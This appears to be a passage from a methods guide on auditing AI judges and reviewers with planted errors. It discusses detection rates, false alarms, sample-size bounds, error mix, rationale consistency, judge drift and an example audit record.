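| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

None of the judges flagged an unaltered step, so the low numbers on the right don't come with false alarms that would call for a stricter threshold. A student who learned a rule from a solution that misstates it would learn it wrong, even if the arithmetic that follows is correct and the error is arguably closer to a slip of the pen than to a misunderstanding. If the set had contained only changed digits, these judges would have had detection rates of 72% to 87%.

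### Equal totals and false alarms

The results of Zubeldia and colleagues show that a total can hide a lot. The table gives detection rates in percent for three reviewing systems. Claude Code is a general coding agent, and Skepthical is a reviewer the researchers built. All three used largely the same detailed instructions.

| System and field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total |
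|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Code, astrophysics | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 58 | 91 | 91 | 84 | 81 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Code caught the same total number of errors in astrophysics, but Claude Code did better on numbers and worse on general issues. GPT-5.5 caught three times as many citation errors in machine learning as in astrophysics. The researchers think this is because models know the machine learning literature better. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, caught citation errors at similar rates in the two fields (47% and 53%). Claude Code could also have opened the cited papers, but it never did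 in the astrophysics runs. A coverage table for citations should therefore record the field and whether a reader needs the cited paper to spot the error.

Zubeldia and colleagues measure false alarms as the share of a system's complaints about unaltered papers that were clearly false. This was below 10% for most systems, but in machine learning papers, 67% of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics were false. An audit should report the number of false complaints as well as the share, because the share can rise while the number falls. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about the machine learning papers instead of 12, but its share of false complaints rose from 9% to 13% because it made far fewer complaints in total.

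A low score in one cell can result from flaws in the foil set. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that five reward models averaged 70% to 75% on a test of ethical judgment. Those averages combined scores above 90% on questions about virtue with scores near chance on two other categories. In one of the weak categories, about half of the pairs joined unrelated texts. With properly matched pairs and a clearer prompt, one model's accuracy in that category rose from 39% to over 99%. An auditor should read the items in the lowest-scoring cells before attributing the scores to the evaluator.

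### Sample size and the mix of errors

Suppose an evaluator catches all 30 of the subtle natural errors in which a real paper doesn't support the claim. If its true miss rate were m, the probability of no misses in 30 independent items would be (1 − m)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095,

so the result is compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%. A handy approximation for the limit is 3/n, which gives 5% for 60 items and 1% for 300. A cell with 15 items, the usual size for one field in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, allows a miss rate of up to 18%. Litvak drew 100 errors from a list of 62 types, fewer than two per type, which is too few to estimate a rate for any of them.

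Gull and colleagues tested their human experts by planting errors among the problems they reviewed, and the experts rejected the errors in all 60 readings. This is good practice for any foil set that people check. But there were only 20 errors, each read by three people, and repeated readings of one item don't count as separate items, so the upper limit on the miss rate is closer to 14% than to 5%. All 20 errors were also wrong numbers or signs, so the result is little evidence of how well the experts would notice a misstated rule.

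The next problem is the mix. In the imaginary set, 320 foils have an invented paper and 80 have a real paper that doesn't support the claim. If an evaluator detects 95% of the former and 60% of the latter, its rate on these 400 foils is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

Among the natural errors, the numbers are 21 and 49, a mix of 30:70. With those weights the rate is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%.

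The same evaluator misses 12% of errors in one mix and 29.5% in the other. The second estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the 80 foils of the rarer type. Its 95% margin is about 7.5 points, compared with 3 points for the first. Doubling the number of unsupported claims would reduce that margin to about 5.5 points, while doubling the number of invented papers would barely change it. Both estimates hold only if the evaluator detects planted and natural errors of a given type equally well, and it may not.

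The natural mix of errors is hard to know because people and models find some errors more easily than others. Litvak suggests correcting for this by dividing the number of errors found of each type by the detection rate for that type. If an evaluator finds 57 invented papers and 84 unsupported claims in real output, the corrected numbers are 57/0.95 = 60 and 84/0.6 = 140, which changes the mix from about 40:60 to 30:70. The method requires someone to confirm that the errors are real, and, as Litvak points out, it fails for any type of error that no system can detect.

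### Leaving out a type of error

If an evaluator was trained on every type of error in the set, its score is little evidence of how well it would detect errors that nobody thought of. To estimate this, a builder can leave one type out of training, test the evaluator on that type, and repeat the process for each type. If the evaluator detects 90% of unsupported claims after training on them but 55% without such training, 55% is the better guide to how it would handle a new type of error. In the caption experiments, training on swapped phrases did little to improve detection of replaced words, which suggests that such gaps can be large.

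A judge that has only a prompt can have a similar problem if the prompt lists the same types of error as the test. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four types of error that correspond to the four modules of Skepthical, and the detailed prompt contains the modules' instructions. This prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate from 37% to 53% in astrophysics and from 44% to 72% in machine learning. It would be useful to know how much of that gain would remain for a type of error the instructions don't mention.

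Whole questions should also be left out of training. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on new answers to mathematics questions. The judges had seen some of these questions in training, with other answers. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they did worse on the unseen questions, by 2 to 10 points. If a builder splits a set at random by answer, some questions will end up in both the training and test sets, and the test score will be too high.

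### Checking the reasons

A judge can choose the right answer for a bad reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, members of Alibaba's Qwen team and their academic partners, measure this with what they call rationale consistency. They start with pairs of answers for which people have explained their preference, and have a language model split each explanation into separate points. The judge being tested lists five reasons and gives its verdict. Another model then matches the judge's reasons with the human points, using each at most once, and gives every match a score s between 0 and 1. For one pair, the result is

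rationale consistency = (sum of s over the best set of matches) / (number of human points),

and the judge's overall score is the average over all pairs.

In one pair, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred. People gave four reasons, including that the other answer left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. The reasons from o3 matched three of these, while those from o3-mini matched none. The smaller model's reasons cited the better answer's emojis and its heading, which promised advertisements under 100 characters, but the model didn't count the characters.

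Even the best models scored only about 0.4, but a perfect score was not always possible, because some explanations have seven points and five reasons can cover at most 71% of those. A judge may also have good reasons that people overlooked. It is more worrying that a judge's consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 when the researchers rewarded it only for correct verdicts. The share of reasons in which it praised one answer without comparing it with the other also rose, from 18% to 62%. Rewarding verdicts and reasons together raised consistency to 0.37.

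Planted errors make this test easier because the builder already knows the reason for the right verdict. Suppose a judge correctly ranks 48 of the 80 pairs with unsupported claims but mentions the cited paper in only 20 of those 48. The other 28 verdicts may be due more to luck or style than to checking citations. Even when the judge names the error, that doesn't prove the error decided the verdict. Repairing the citation and asking again would show whether the verdict depends on it.

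### Comparing scores with results in use

A more accurate evaluator doesn't always train a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. On a fixed test of story pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. The researchers then used the judges to train language models to write stories. Each model repeatedly wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and training made the model more likely to write stories like the chosen one. A larger evaluator rated the results.

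In seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate judges produced the model with the higher peak rating. The researchers also tried one reasoning judge at several points in its own training. The version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better model than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. This may be because the fixed test used stories by people, while the judges had to compare stories by a changing model.

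These results depend on the larger evaluator, which itself gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same model family as the judges. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from models trained by the verdict-only judges in 42, or about half. In one of the settings with a high rating, 94% of the trained model's stories began with the same line. The study is therefore good evidence that the two rankings can differ, but weak evidence about which judges were better. Wang and colleagues had more success with a judge trained on both verdicts and reasons. It was more accurate than one trained on verdicts alone, and a model trained with it scored 69% instead of 62% on creative writing.

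An auditor can also compare candidate evaluators without training anything. Each evaluator picks the best of 16 answers from the model it will supervise, and people check the citations in the answers it picks. If the evaluator with the highest score on the foil set doesn't pick the answers with the fewest faulty citations, the faults left in its picks may include a type that the set lacks.

### Renewing the set

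Singh and colleagues also studied how well trained judges work as language models improve. They collected pairs of right and wrong answers from older, weaker models and from newer, stronger ones, then trained judges on each collection and tested them on both. The table shows the results for one judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B, as differences in percentage points from its accuracy when trained and tested on older models' answers. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer whichever order the two appeared in.

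| Training answers | Tested on older models' answers | Tested on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| From older models | 0 | −5.5 |
| From newer models | +0.2 | +1.5 |

Across nine combinations of model and training method, judges trained on older answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 points of accuracy when tested on newer ones. Training on newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points and changed accuracy on older answers by −3.3 to +2.1 points. Retraining from scratch may not be necessary, because in three further experiments, judges given extra training on newer answers came within 3.3 points of judges trained only on those answers, and two of the three came within a point.

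A test set becomes outdated for the same reason. Its foils may contain mistakes that current models rarely make, so an evaluator's score stays high while its usefulness declines. Adding new natural errors whenever the supervised model changes substantially is more practical than waiting for the detection rate on fresh errors to fall, because small declines are hard to see. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 old foils and as many new ones. A published set also needs renewal because later models may train on it. Litvak published all 100 errors anyway, reasoning that others can easily repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

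### Separating the models

If one language model wrote the foils, checked them and was also among the evaluators tested on them, its habits would affect the result at all three stages. Ideally, a model from a different developer would do each job, and people would check at least a sample of the foils.

The peer-review benchmark falls short of this in two ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in the machine learning papers and was also one of the reviewers. There is no obvious sign that this helped it, since its detection rate with detailed instructions was 14 points higher in machine learning than in astrophysics, compared with 19 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. The benchmark also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether mathematical complaints were false. If that module misses certain errors, the benchmark may count false alarms against Skepthical's competitors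 but not against Skepthical.

Gull and colleagues kept a stricter separation, in which none of the 11 models they evaluated had served as a judge or supplied answers for developing the scoring method. When they replaced their judge with one from another developer on 201 solutions, no model's score changed by more than two percentage points. They also found no sign that judges in an earlier design favored their own developers' models, but most of those judges' verdicts on faulty steps were still wrong. Keeping these roles separate removes one source of error but does not ensure that the judges are accurate enough.

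### A record to accompany the set

Most of what an audit finds fits on a page. For the imaginary citation set, the record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing an evaluator to flag faulty citations in research summaries |
| Contents | 500 foils, with the coverage table; 250 harmless changes and 200 unaltered answers |
| Known gaps | No planted missing citations; few subtle invented papers; English only |
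| Who did what | A script and model A made the foils; three people checked each one; no model from A's developer is among the evaluators tested |
| Excluded items | 14 on which the checkers disagreed, published separately |
| Artifact check | A classifier that can't see the references picks the foil 53% of the time |
| Reference result | Invented papers 304 of 320 (95% interval 92–97%); unsupported claims 48 of 80 (49–70%); false alarms listed separately |
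| Estimate for use | 70.5% on those two types, with weights from 70 natural errors |
| Reasons | 20 of the 48 correct verdicts on unsupported claims mention the cited paper |
| Unseen type | 55% on unsupported claims after training without them |
| Results in use | Faulty citations in the answers each evaluator picked from 16, counted by people |
| Renewal | Natural errors collected in November 2026; collect more when the supervised model changes |
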